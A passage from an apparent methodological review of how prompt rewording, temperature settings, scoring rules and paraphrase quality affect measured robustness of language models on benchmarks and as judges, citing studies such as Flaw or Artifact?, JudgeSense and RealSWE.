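A very erratic model can look robust in this kind of comparison. *JudgeSense* measures how often a model acting as judge gives the same verdict under two differently worded instructions, and subtracts how often it does so under an unchanged instruction. When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku repeated its rating 99.8 per cent of the time under the same instruction and 79.2 per cent under a reworded one, a loss of about 21 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only about 5 points, from 67.0 to 61.6 per cent, but it was less consistent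 than Claude Haiku in both conditions and had little agreement left to lose. *JudgeSense* therefore reports such differences but does not interpret them when agreement between reruns is below 90 per cent.

### What a temperature of zero hides

Many researchers avoid run-to-run noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. This hides the model's uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Faghih and colleagues used this setting in their first study of reworded questions.

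Suppose a model must answer with a single letter and gives the right letter a probability of 51 per cent and a wrong one 49 per cent. A small change in wording swaps the two probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model goes from always right to always wrong. With ordinary sampling, it would be right about half of the time under either wording, and the rewording would lower accuracy by only 2 points. The change matters to a company that runs the model at a temperature of zero, but it doesn't show that the model understands only one of the wordings.

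Wang measured how temperature changes the sources of variance, using the same split as the NIST model described earlier. He calls the variance within questions prediction noise and the variance between questions data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature made answers to each question more consistent but increased the differences between questions. Lowering it can also change a model's average score, whereas averaging several answers at an ordinary temperature reduces the noise without changing the expected score.

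Averaging repeated answers can be well worth the extra computation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the researcher compares only overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the benchmarks Wang studied, prediction noise was larger than data noise in comparisons between two models. He counts the effects of prompt format as prediction noise too, so his figures don't isolate the effect of wording.

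A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical responses. Jack and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial models responded differently to the same prompt at this setting, and a study that traced such differences to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change which word the model picks when two words have nearly equal probabilities.

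Even perfect agreement between reruns of one prompt doesn't show that other wordings would give the same results. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of how models select genes from experimental data, found that two similar prompts led to different selections, although each gave highly stable results when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference in selections may have been justified.

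### Strict scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording

*Flaw or Artifact?* makes the strongest case that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. The researchers tested four open and three commercial models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual rules and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

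The multiple-choice tests were usually scored by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, not by reading a written response. This can go wrong when the template changes the form of the answer. For example, one template required the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model about to write "I" may give every option letter a tiny probability, and the most probable letter may not be the option it would have named.

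With this rule, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the science exam ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more consistent with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order. Both columns cover the same models.

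| Benchmark | Models | Usual rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | One open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper also reports higher correlations for the judge, such as 0.90 on GPQA-Diamond, but these include the three commercial models. Among the four open models alone, the ranking on GPQA-Diamond still depended a good deal on the template.

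On MATH, the usual rules were as good as the judge because the scoring program could recognize different ways of writing the same mathematical expression, so a benchmark with good enough rules doesn't need a model as judge. The judge also helped with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, reducing the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points. Some of the large template effects that earlier studies found in models of that generation may therefore also have come from scoring.

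The claim that models are robust holds better for averages than for single answers. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Even with human marking, only 73 per cent of the questions had the same result (all right or all wrong) under every template, and on GPQA-Diamond only 52 per cent did. The researchers regard this as high agreement.

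That share also depends on the number of templates. If each answer had a 2.6 per cent chance of differing from the usual result for its question, 27 per cent of questions would change at least once in 12 tries. The study used a temperature of zero and reports no reruns, so its data can't show how many of the observed changes came from near ties.

### Reworded requests that draw prose

The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* explicitly varied the form of the answer. Rewording the content of a request can also change the form of the answer, as Liu and Meng (2026) found in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five small models from 2025 at a temperature of zero. Some of the original requests called for a bare label or a single letter, but the models often responded to the variants in conversational prose, which a program that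 looks for an exact match marks as wrong. How often this happened depended more on the type of task than on the model.

A more lenient scoring program would still have marked most of these responses wrong. Only about 22 per cent of the responses to variants of these requests contained the correct label anywhere, and about 78 per cent used none of the permitted answers. Some of that 78 per cent may still have been right in substance. For example, describing a film review as "full of praise" amounts to classifying it as positive, and a human or a model could mark that response correct.

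The models are at fault only if the variants kept the instruction to give just a label. If a variant dropped it, prose is a reasonable response and the test has measured the effect of a missing instruction. The failure rate for the original requests is also needed to work out how much of the 78 per cent is due to rewording.

### Is a format failure a real failure?

In the study by Maiti and Chowdhury, Qwen's missing brackets would stop a program that needs them to read the answer, even though the category was right. The fall from 98 to 31 per cent is therefore the most important result in the study for a company building such a program, and a lenient judge would have hidden it. But it is a distraction for someone who wants to know whether Qwen can classify news. Reporting separate scores for the answer and the format serves both readers.

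This defence of strict scoring doesn't apply to comparing the probabilities of options. If the program marks a model wrong because of the probability of a letter, but the model would have written the right answer in the format the template requested, a user would not have seen a failure.

Judges also make mistakes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge's agreement with the human markers was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases about a story. In one case, the choice of judge also affected the measured instability. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across the ARC-Challenge templates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own.

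Small error rates strongly affect all-correct scores. If a judge randomly gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, an item that a model answers correctly under all 12 templates will look unstable more than a fifth of the time (1 − 0.98¹²).

The wording of the judge's own instructions is another source of error. In a direct reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*, *JudgeSense* found that rewording these instructions reduced agreement by 18.1 points on coherence ratings, 5.7 on whether a statement is true, 4.5 on which of two responses is better and 3.4 on which of two passages is more relevant, after subtracting disagreement between reruns. Only the first two drops were clearly above the benchmark's 2-point threshold after allowing for similarities between models from the same company. Checking a response against a known answer is easier than any of these tasks, so the drops in *Flaw or Artifact?* were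 probably smaller. Studies of open requests, such as Cao and colleagues', depend on harder judgments.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models judged ten questions 20 times with each of two similar prompts, and for several questions the majority verdict changed with the prompt. A change in the majority of 20 runs is less likely to be chance than a change in a single verdict, but many of the affected questions were borderline, and one prompt added step-by-step instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six features, such as the role they give the judge and whether they use commands. None of the features consistently raised agreement between different judges, so finding a better phrasing may not be easy.

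A researcher can account for a judge's random errors by having it grade every rerun separately, so that the errors affect the reruns as much as the rewrites. This doesn't help if the judge's scores depend on style. For example, a reworded request might lead a model to write longer responses, and the judge might give long responses higher scores whatever their quality. People could detect such a bias by grading a sample of the responses without knowing which wording produced them.

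## Do the rewrites still ask the same question?

If a rewrite changes the question, a good model will give a different answer. The scoring program still uses the answer to the original question, so it marks the new answer wrong, and the study records the paraphraser's mistake as instability in the model. Reruns and better scoring rules can't reveal this error, because the model may give the new answer every time and the program already reads it correctly. Someone has to check that the two wordings are semantically equivalent, meaning that they pose the same question and have the same correct answer.

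### Three accidental changes

Bentham and Srikumar (2026), in *InfiniteScienceGym*, built a benchmark in which a program invents research projects with data files, writes formulaic questions about them and calculates the answers from the data. Three language models then reworded the questions in the style of a researcher. Their rewrites include these changes:

- One question covers only measurements in which oscillations took at most 269.3 seconds to die out. In Qwen3 4B's rewrite, they "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which reverses the condition.
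- Another question specifies a chi-square test at a significance level of 0.01. Gemma 3 27B kept the level but dropped the test, so a model could reasonably choose a different test and reach a different conclusion.
- A question about fermentation covers files with a pH of 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0. Gemma turned this list into a range from 4.0 to 6.0, which would also include 5.5.

The change to the pH values is harmless because the files in that project contain only pH values of 4, 5, 6 and 7, so both wordings select the same data. An auditor who compares only the wordings might still reject the rewrite, so the share of rewrites that auditors reject can be higher than the share that leads to wrong scores.

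### The cost of checking

A researcher on Mizrahi and colleagues' team read about 5,000 machine-written templates for 25 tasks. Lunardi and colleagues needed 264,761 rewrites, five for nearly every question. At half a minute per text, reading the templates would take about 42 hours and reading the rewrites about 2,200 hours, more than a working year for one person. Half a minute is optimistic for a law or physics question, because the reader must know the subject to notice when a small change matters. Adding questions to an exam also increases the number of rewrites to read, but not the number of templates.

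Faulty templates are also easier to notice in the results. A template that no longer describes the task usually lowers scores across all items, whereas a faulty rewrite of one item produces a single wrong answer that looks just like a flip.

Checking a random sample of rewrites is enough to estimate what share are faulty. If the true share is 5 per cent, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about 2 points, however large the benchmark is. But removing all the faulty rewrites requires checking every rewrite, and most researchers use programs and models to do that.

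### What each check can miss

The easiest precaution is to restrict what the paraphraser may do. Faghih and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Mini to keep the meaning and gave it one randomly chosen hint for each rewrite, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a polite tone. They discarded rewrites that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. This removes trivial rewrites, but also some that are least likely to have changed the meaning.

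Restrictions on the paraphraser can also introduce errors. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and to complete sentence fragments naturally, but their prompt did not include the answer options. In HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a scene, a paraphraser following these instructions might complete "She picks up the kettle and" with "fills it with water", and then none of the options would fit. Avoiding negations is also risky when the question is which statement is not true.

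A program can check that every number and formula in the original also appears in the rewrite. Some researchers avoid copying errors by keeping such details away from the paraphraser, as Bentham and Srikumar did when they replaced file paths with a placeholder and put them back afterwards. But matching numbers doesn't catch changes to the words around them. The reversed condition about oscillations would pass, since 269.3 is still there. The check would also reject a faithful rewrite that turns "0.0" into "zero", unless the program recognized number words.

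Two-way entailment checks the whole text. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Tom bought three red apples" entails "Tom bought three apples", but not the reverse, so testing both directions can detect a rewrite that drops "red". Faghih and colleagues used a small model trained to judge entailment and required a score of at least 0.75 in each direction. However, such models learn from pairs of statements, and a question doesn't state anything that could be true or false. The check is therefore likely to work better on the facts in a word problem than on its final question, where a rewrite might change "How many apples are left?" to "How many apples did he eat?"

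A larger language model can judge directly whether two questions are interchangeable. In the main version of Faghih and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-Mini judged its own rewrites. If it misread a question when rewriting it, it may well make the same mistake when judging the result. Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate its own paraphrases, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.447 with those of human experts, partly because almost all the ratings were 4 or 5.

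Requiring several judges to agree catches more errors, but also removes many good rewrites. On GSM8K, an average of 8.44 rewrites per problem passed Faghih and colleagues' original checks. Adding GPT-5 as a judge reduced this to 7.30, a drop of about 14 per cent, while adding GPT-5.4-Mini instead reduced it to 4.37, a drop of 48 per cent. Human annotators disagreed with the original checks in only 7.6 per cent of cases, so most of GPT-5.4-Mini's rejections were probably unnecessary.

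Human annotators can notice changes that all these methods miss, but they also make mistakes, particularly if they compare two questions without solving them. For example, they may notice a change in what "each" refers to only when they do the calculation.

### Comparing the audits

The percentages in the next table are not all measures of the same thing.

| Study and material | Sample | Judge | Criterion | Passed |
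|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues, GSM8K | 380 pairs | People | Asks exactly the same thing | 92.4% |
| MATH-500 | 180 pairs | People | Same | 94.6% |
| SimpleQA | 460 pairs | People | Same | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 232 pairs | People | Same | 98.0% |
| GSM8K, after stricter filtering | Not stated | People | Same | About 97.7% |
| Bentham and Srikumar, GPT-OSS 20B | 50 questions | The researchers | Semantically equivalent | 96% |
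| Qwen3 4B | 50 questions | The researchers | Same | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 questions | The researchers | Same | 62% |
| Romanou and colleagues, word-level edits | 2,400 edited questions | GPT-5 | Needed information survives | 99.8% |

Faghih and colleagues describe their percentages as agreement between people and the automatic checks. If all the audited pairs had passed those checks, as the paper implies, the percentages also show how many of the rewrites people accepted. Because the samples are small, the true GSM8K figure could be anywhere from about 90 to 95 per cent.

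Bentham and Srikumar's samples are even smaller, but the gap between 96 and 62 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Neither fluency nor the paraphraser's size predicted equivalence. Gemma, the largest of the three models, did worst even though 96 per cent of its rewrites were fluent.

The choice of paraphraser had a large effect on the scores, shown here as percentages of 500 questions answered correctly.

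| Model tested | Original questions | GPT-OSS 20B's rewrites | Qwen3 4B's rewrites | Gemma 3 27B's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 26.9 |

A researcher who used only Gemma's rewrites would have reported that rewording lowers Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 16 points. With GPT-OSS 20B's rewrites, the score fell by less than 2 points, which could be chance. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to come from the quality of the rewrites, so Bentham and Srikumar report results for each paraphraser separately and advise caution with those for Qwen and Gemma.

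The highest figure in the audit table, 99.8 per cent, is for typing errors, deleted short words, and merged or split words, not paraphrases. It uses the weaker criterion described earlier, which even a badly mangled question can pass. GPT-5 found only five failures, including some where an edit broke up a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a word such as "of" that connected two quantities.

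Human annotators seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. The two agreed on 94 per cent of the questions they both judged. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a failure, nearly all of the remaining 6 per cent must be questions that people rejected and GPT-5 accepted. The share that people accepted would then be closer to 94 per cent than to 99.8.

Romanou and colleagues asked three experts to rate the quality of the actual paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5. This is a good result, but a paraphrase rated 4 can still differ slightly in meaning from the original, so the figure is not the share of rewrites that are equivalent.

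### Can the models' answers validate the rewrites?

Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checks to future work and rely on an indirect argument. They added each question's rewrites one at a time and counted how many different answers the question had received so far. The number rose steadily, whether they added the rewrites in the original order or in reverse. They argue that rewrites with a different meaning might have produced an erratic or reversed pattern.

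Adding a wording can never reduce the number of different answers, whatever the wording says, so a reversed pattern is impossible. Invalid rewrites would also produce a steady rise. Suppose a model never changes its answer to a valid rewrite, but 5 per cent of rewrites ask something else and get a different answer. As researchers added five rewrites, in any order, the share of questions with a single answer would fall from 100 per cent to 95, 90, 86, 81 and then 77 per cent. The other 23 per cent would have more than one answer, which is within the 15 to 30 per cent that the study found. The pattern therefore can't rule out faulty rewrites, though it doesn't show that there were any.

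The study also found that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last of the five rewrites of each question. This suggests that GPT-4o mini's rewrites did not get worse from first to fifth. But the scores would also match if the same share of first and fifth rewrites were invalid.

The 34 models' answers could provide a better test of whether a rewrite still asks the same question. If it doesn't, the strongest models should tend to change their answers together, often to the same new option, whereas models that are merely unstable should each change their answers on different rewrites. Researchers could first read the rewrites where several strong models change their answers, although a valid but confusing rewrite could also mislead several models at once.

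### Templates can drift too

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that a small number of templates and a human review don't guarantee equivalence. Claude 3 Opus wrote four new versions of each judging prompt, and people reviewed them. A program that measures similarity of meaning gave pairs of versions an average of 0.93 out of 1, and three language models gave them 79 to 84 per cent. Three annotators then rated whether the prompts in each pair required the same evaluation task, and their average was only 76 out of 100. The paper treats this as high equivalence, but it leaves room for real differences. (It is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that 76 per cent of the pairs were equivalent.)

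In one pair, the original question is whether a response is "understandable", and the reworded question is whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to the original and no to the new version may have interpreted both questions correctly.

This kind of drift is probably not the main cause of the judges' instability, though. The researchers also had ten people rate responses under the different versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the people was 0.80, while the models' agreement across versions averaged 0.40 at most. Having people do the task under both wordings is more informative than asking them whether the wordings look alike, because it shows how much a difference in meaning affects the results. However, it is much more practical for five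 templates than for a quarter of a million rewrites.

### A few bad rewrites can ruin an all-correct score

Suppose a share e of rewrites is invalid and the errors are independent of each other. A perfect model answers every question as worded, so the scoring program marks it wrong on each invalid rewrite whose correct answer has changed. If all the invalid rewrites are of this kind, the chance that the model passes all k rewrites of an item is

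P(all right) = (1 − e)ᵏ.

| Invalid rewrites | Average accuracy | All 5 right | All 8 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 78% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| 7.6% | 92.4% | 67% | 53% | 45% |

If 3 per cent of rewrites are invalid, a perfect model loses only 3 points of average accuracy, but its all-correct score, the share of items where it passes all eight rewrites, falls to 78 per cent. A reader would wrongly conclude that more than a fifth of its knowledge depends on the wording. The all-correct score is therefore a concern even when an audit finds 97 per cent of rewrites valid.

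Paraphrasing errors lower the all-correct score less if they are concentrated in a few items. A paraphraser that misunderstands a difficult original may spoil all eight rewrites of that item and no rewrites of other items. If all the errors fell this way, the perfect model's all-correct score would be 97 per cent, the same as its average.

Errors of both kinds seem to occur in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. On MATH-500, Qwen-3 8B with reasoning turned on solved all 137 problems in their original wording but averaged 97.2 per cent across wordings. Most of the loss came from three problems for which its most common answer was wrong. Its answers varied very little across wordings of the same problem. Faulty rewrites are a plausible explanation for the three failures, since the model could solve the originals but consistently failed on the rewrites.

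On GSM8K, the losses were more scattered across problems. GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 4.3 points below its accuracy on the original problems, but its majority accuracy, which counts only the most common result for each problem, was only 0.4 points below. Most of the rewrites it failed were therefore of problems it usually solved, so the assumption of independent errors is more realistic here.

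### Could bad rewrites explain the losses on GSM8K?

All 13 models in the main GSM8K comparison lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Loss in points | Loss if 5% of rewrites are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 94.9 | 89.6 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
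| Llama-3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The last column gives the loss expected if a model fails every invalid rewrite of a problem it could otherwise solve and nothing else changes. These estimates are close to the GPT models' actual losses. GPT-4.1-Mini lost more than GPT-3.5, whereas a stronger model would be expected to lose much less if unfamiliar wording were the only problem. Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 0.6B lost more than estimated, so they probably had other difficulties besides the invalid rewrites.

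This explanation is possible, because people in the audit disagreed with the checks on 7.6 per cent of the GSM8K pairs. The audit doesn't prove it, because some of those rewrites may have kept the correct answer. All the models could also have losses of similar size because they became familiar with the original wording in training.

The effect on all-correct accuracy could be much larger. The paper gives two incompatible figures for GPT-4.1, and only the lower one, 70.0 per cent, fits its other results. About 5.3 per cent of GPT-4.1's results differed from the most common result for the same problem. These can make up at most half of the results for any problem, so at least 10.6 per cent of problems must have had mixed results. The higher figure would allow only 9.3 per cent.

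Suppose a model solves the same 94 per cent of original problems as GPT-4.1 and always answers a valid rewrite as it answered the original. If 3 per cent of rewrites are invalid and each problem has 8.44 rewrites on average, its all-correct accuracy would be about 73 per cent. Invalid rewrites could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between 94 and 70 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost no more than about 0.4 points on any of the three kinds of paraphrase from Romanou and colleagues. Unless gains on other questions offset the losses, very few of those rewrites can have changed the correct option, so GPT-5's loss of about 5 points on the same rewrites must have another cause. These were multiple-choice questions, where a slight change in meaning matters less than in a calculation because the original option may still be the best of the four.

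### What changes after stricter filtering?

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only rewrites that both GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5 accepted. The table shows the mismatch rate, which is the percentage of questions where the original result differed from the most common result.

| Model | One judge | With GPT-5 as an additional judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 2.66 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
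| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.08 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12 | 2.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70 | 12.77 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68 | 13.10 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70 | 18.78 |

The researchers conclude that invalid rewrites don't explain the instability. This is convincing for the weaker models, whose mismatch rates hardly changed. But the rates for the stronger models in the table fell by 28 to 49 per cent, so invalid rewrites may have caused a substantial part of their measured instability. This is expected, because a strong model makes few mistakes of its own, so errors in the test make up a larger share of its failures. Invalid rewrites also push the figures up, which casts doubt on the researchers' description of their results as a lower bound on instability.

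The mismatch rate is a poor test of the arithmetic above, because one bad rewrite out of eight rarely changes that rate. In the paper's charts, a substantial gap between any-correct and all-correct accuracy remains after stricter filtering. But even at 97.7 per cent agreement, if the other 2.3 per cent of rewrites are invalid, a perfect model would answer all seven rewrites of a problem correctly only 85 per cent of the time. A fair comparison would also keep the number of rewrites per problem the same before and after filtering, because the gap depends on that number.

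Researchers could reduce the remaining uncertainty by reading the rewrites that a strong model fails after solving the original. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, that would be a few hundred of about 8,200 rewrites. The set should also include some rewrites that the model passed, and the readers should not know which are which, because someone who expects to find a fault is more likely to see one.

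## Can a rewrite keep the meaning and still change what the item tests?

Two questions can have the same meaning and correct answer but differ in difficulty. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A rewrite might state that the price of the bat equals the price of the ball plus $1.00. This wording is close to the equation itself, so the solver is less likely to make the usual mistake. Other rewrites make an item harder, for example by moving the question from the end of a long paragraph to the middle.

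A model may score lower on valid rewrites because it is sensitive to wording, but there are other possible causes. The rewrites may be harder, or the paraphraser's style may put the model at a disadvantage. The model may also have seen the original questions in training, which would make them easier for it than the rewrites.

### Item cloning

Testing organizations dealt with differences in difficulty between versions of a question long before anyone reworded benchmarks for language models. An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, needs a large stock of questions. Cloning, or producing many variants of one parent item, is a cheap way to get them. In *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, Glas and van der Linden (2003) allow for possible differences between clones of one item in difficulty and other properties. Their procedure first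 selects the family of clones that best suits the candidate, then picks one of its clones at random.

Glas (2005), in *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, describes the model behind this method. The properties of each clone come from a normal distribution that belongs to the parent item. In one version, the probability that a candidate answers a clone correctly follows an extended form of the formula in PromptEval:

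P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the clone's difficulty. The added parameters are a, how sharply the clone separates strong candidates from weak ones, and c, the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. For a question with four options, c is 0.25. If a is 1, a candidate whose ability equals the parent item's difficulty has a 62.5 per cent chance of answering the parent correctly. The chance rises to 72 per cent on a clone half a unit easier and falls to 53 per cent on one half a unit harder.

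The same model can describe a benchmark item and its rewrites, with a language model as the candidate. Rewrites probably vary less than clones, which often have new names and numbers as well as new wording. But the formula shows why a language model that understands every rewrite can still get some right and others wrong.

Rewrites that vary in difficulty can also lower the average score, even if they are no harder than the original on average. Suppose there is no guessing and a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering the original correctly. If one rewrite is a unit easier and another a unit harder, its chances are 96 and 77 per cent, an average of 86.5. The easier rewrite raises the chance only slightly because it was already close to 100 per cent. If the model starts at 10 per cent, the same changes raise the average to 13.5. Mixing easier and harder rewrites therefore moves scores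 towards the middle, so rewording will appear to hurt a strong model and help a weak one.

Faghih and colleagues found something like this on TruthfulQA. All six models that scored above 50 per cent on the original questions did worse on average across the wordings, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Of the seven that scored below 50 per cent, five did better, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. These differences are small for a set of about 400 questions. The pattern also did not hold on SimpleQA, where every model scored below 40 per cent on the original wording, but ten of the 13 lost accuracy and none gained more than 0.1 points. Varying difficulty may explain part of the change on TruthfulQA, but the SimpleQA losses need another explanation.

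### Items that depend on their wording

Some questions are hard only because of how they are phrased. For example, "one" is a tempting answer to "How many months have 28 days?", but all twelve months have at least 28. If a paraphraser writes "How many months have at least 28 days?", the question is clearer and the answer is still twelve, but the item no longer tests whether the model avoids that mistake. A paraphraser told to write naturally and clearly may well make this kind of change.

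Rewording breaks puns even more easily. The answer to the old riddle "What is black and white and red all over?" is "a newspaper", because "red" sounds like "read". If "scarlet" replaces "red", the riddle has no good answer. A judge that compares word meanings might still accept the rewrite, since scarlet is a shade of red.

Rewording could also make TruthfulQA easier, by removing whatever invites the popular but false answer. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, the stronger models scored lower after rewording, which suggests that this did not happen often or that other effects outweighed it. For a benchmark of riddles or trick questions, it would be safer to mark the words that each item depends on and forbid the paraphraser to change them. Some items would then have almost nothing left to reword, and the researcher should leave those out of the test.

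### Bug reports as short requests

A rewrite can also keep a request's correct answer but remove information that makes the answer easier to find. This happens when researchers reword benchmark prompts to resemble what people type. *SWE-bench* (2023) gives a coding agent a problem report from GitHub and runs tests to check whether the agent's changes fix the problem. Such reports tend to be longer and more formal than the requests programmers type to an agent.

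In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the reports with 718 real requests. In 88 per cent of the requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a detail such as a link or a date. Only 7 per cent of the items in two later versions of the benchmark were as sparse. The language was casual in 87 per cent of the requests, while it was formal in 94 per cent of the benchmark items.

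An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned the reports into user-style requests, but according to Kim and colleagues it changed several properties of a report at once. To separate style from information, Kim's team had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of each report by the kind of information they contained, then rewrite them in a casual style without changing code, error messages or file paths. They could then remove one kind of information at a time. They ran every version three times and used the same tests to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of 192 bugs that four models fixed.

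| Model | Original report | All information, casual style | Problem and desired behaviour only | Problem only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 56.4 | 52.8 | 45.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 46.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 45.7 |

Casual style made no difference on average for bugs, but it lowered the success rate for feature requests by an average of 1.8 points. Across four models and two kinds of task, none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered the success rate by about 8 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models.

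Suppose a user writes that a function crashes on empty input. The agent could stop the crash by making the function return zero, return nothing or display a clear error message, but the tests may accept only one of these. The short request therefore also tests whether the agent can work out what the maintainers wanted, and sometimes the agent can only guess. This is reasonable to test, because users do write such requests, but it isn't sensitivity to paraphrase. A researcher who compared only the original reports with the short casual requests would have seen a large drop in performance and might have blamed the casual language.

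### Text that suits the model

A paraphraser's style may also make questions easier for the tested models. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility because GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered accuracy so little in their test. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points for the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The middle column includes alterations other than typing errors.

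| Model | Changes to words and spacing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 8.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 9.27 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 0.00 |

The researchers offer two explanations. Models may cope well with paraphrase, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing varied human phrasing with more uniform language or with the kind of text that models handle more easily. In the second case, a model might lose a few points because the wording is new and gain them back because the text is smoother, so the table would show a loss close to zero.

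Some of the results fit this idea. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most helpful kind of paraphrase raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, so at least some rewrites were easier for it than the originals. GPT-5's result is harder to explain. If models did better on text from their own family, GPT-5 should have benefited the most from paraphrases by another OpenAI model, but it lost far more accuracy than any other model tested.

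The comparison with typing errors can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect faulty text to lower scores more than fluent text under either one. A better test would compare GPT-4o's paraphrases with fluent rewordings of the same questions by people. If the human versions lowered the models' scores by several points and also passed the checks of meaning, the low figures in the table would be due in good part to GPT-4o's style. A researcher could then have GPT-4o reword the human versions. If the scores recovered, GPT-4o's smoothing of the text would be the likely cause.

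### How people reword a request

Research on search engines has the best data on how people word the same request differently. *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* (2025) defines query variants as alternative formulations of the same information need. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues collected them for 100 topics in *UQV100*. For each topic, they wrote a short backstory about someone who needs information and asked online workers what they would type into a search engine. The 263 workers supplied 10,835 queries, of which 5,764 were different after spelling correction, or about 58 per topic.

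The wordings also led to different results. To evaluate a search engine, people must judge whether the documents it finds are relevant. *Judgment Pool Effects Caused by Query Variations* (Moffat, 2016) used the same collection and found that the number of documents to judge depended as much on the number of query variations as on the number of search systems.

Language models don't fully reproduce this variety. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports that they can reproduce human query variants to a limited extent, and that the resulting pool of documents is similar to the one from human queries. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), model-written queries led to different evaluation outcomes than human ones, and the researchers concluded that models could not yet replace human searchers. The model-written queries also varied more in syntax, which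 counts against the assumption that text by models is always more uniform, although search queries are much shorter than exam questions and the models had different instructions.

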